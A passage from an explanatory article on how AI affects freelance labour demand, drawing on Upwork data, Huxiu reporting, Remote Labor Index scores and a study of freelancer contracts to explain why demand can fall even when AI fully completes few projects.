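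If prices follow the same kind of curve as working hours, the median and average imply that about 73% of RLI projects cost less than $500, which would put most of them within the price range that Upwork's managers described. Yet the best agents could complete hardly any of them. Huxiu describes easier small contracts, such as translating an ordinary document, designing an event poster or writing a few product descriptions.

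Other freelance work is growing. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average revenue per contract fell by 13%. Together these imply that total revenue from such contracts rose by

1.90 × 0.87 − 1 ≈ 65%

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is compatible with the falling average price of AI projects, which can still be bigger than other projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work, but Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* had already reported in June 2025, from Upwork's data, that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work and adding demand for AI-related jobs.

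The reassuring reading of late 2025 was wrong about some freelancers, because translators were already losing contracts when the best agent completed only six of 240 projects. The alarming reading of July 2026 has only partial support. The losses were growing, but the effect that Siddiq and Zhang measured was modest after more than three years, and their data end before the score jumped. It is too early to tell whether demand for freelancers will fall now that the score has risen. The score and the hiring data may also concern different work, because audio production counts as unexposed in the hiring data, while sound effects and vocal separation were among the few RLI projects that agents completed in 2025.

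### How demand falls when no project is fully automated

An RLI project passes only if the AI's work is as good as a professional's, but a client with a small budget may not need that quality. A café owner who used to pay a designer $80 for a poster might now make a slightly worse one with a chatbot in ten minutes. The designer loses the order even though a grader would fail the AI's poster. Huxiu says small contracts are disappearing mainly because clients do the work themselves with AI and never post the job.

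Freelancers' own use of AI can also reduce the amount of paid work. If 100 projects each take ten hours and an AI tool saves three hours on each, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 700, even though a person still completes every project and the automation rate is zero. Clients would have to order about 143 projects to bring the total back to 1,000 hours, which could happen if lower prices attract enough new orders. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives such growth in demand as one reason why AI's ability to do tasks is not a forecast of job losses. It also cites customers who want to deal with a person and institutions that need someone to be accountable.

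The same uncertainty applies to companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) presents evidence that individual firms are using AI in place of labor, but says total demand for workers could still be rising, for example because firms need people to set up and maintain the AI.

AI can also change who gets the work. Siddiq and Zhang tested how well four kinds of information predict a freelancer's contracts, namely their self-description, their education and experience, their reputation on the site, and their hourly rate. They measured the importance of each by how much it changed the prediction on average, across models using every combination of the four. After ChatGPT's release, the first three together lost about 7.8% of their importance in the work most exposed to AI relative to unexposed work, while hourly rate gained about 1.1%. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that cheaper freelancers in the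 most exposed work were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with AI is good enough, though the researchers can't fully separate this from changes in the kinds of jobs on offer.

Some experienced freelancers gain from AI. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used it to serve twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour. Unless the market grew, other consultants could have had those additional clients.
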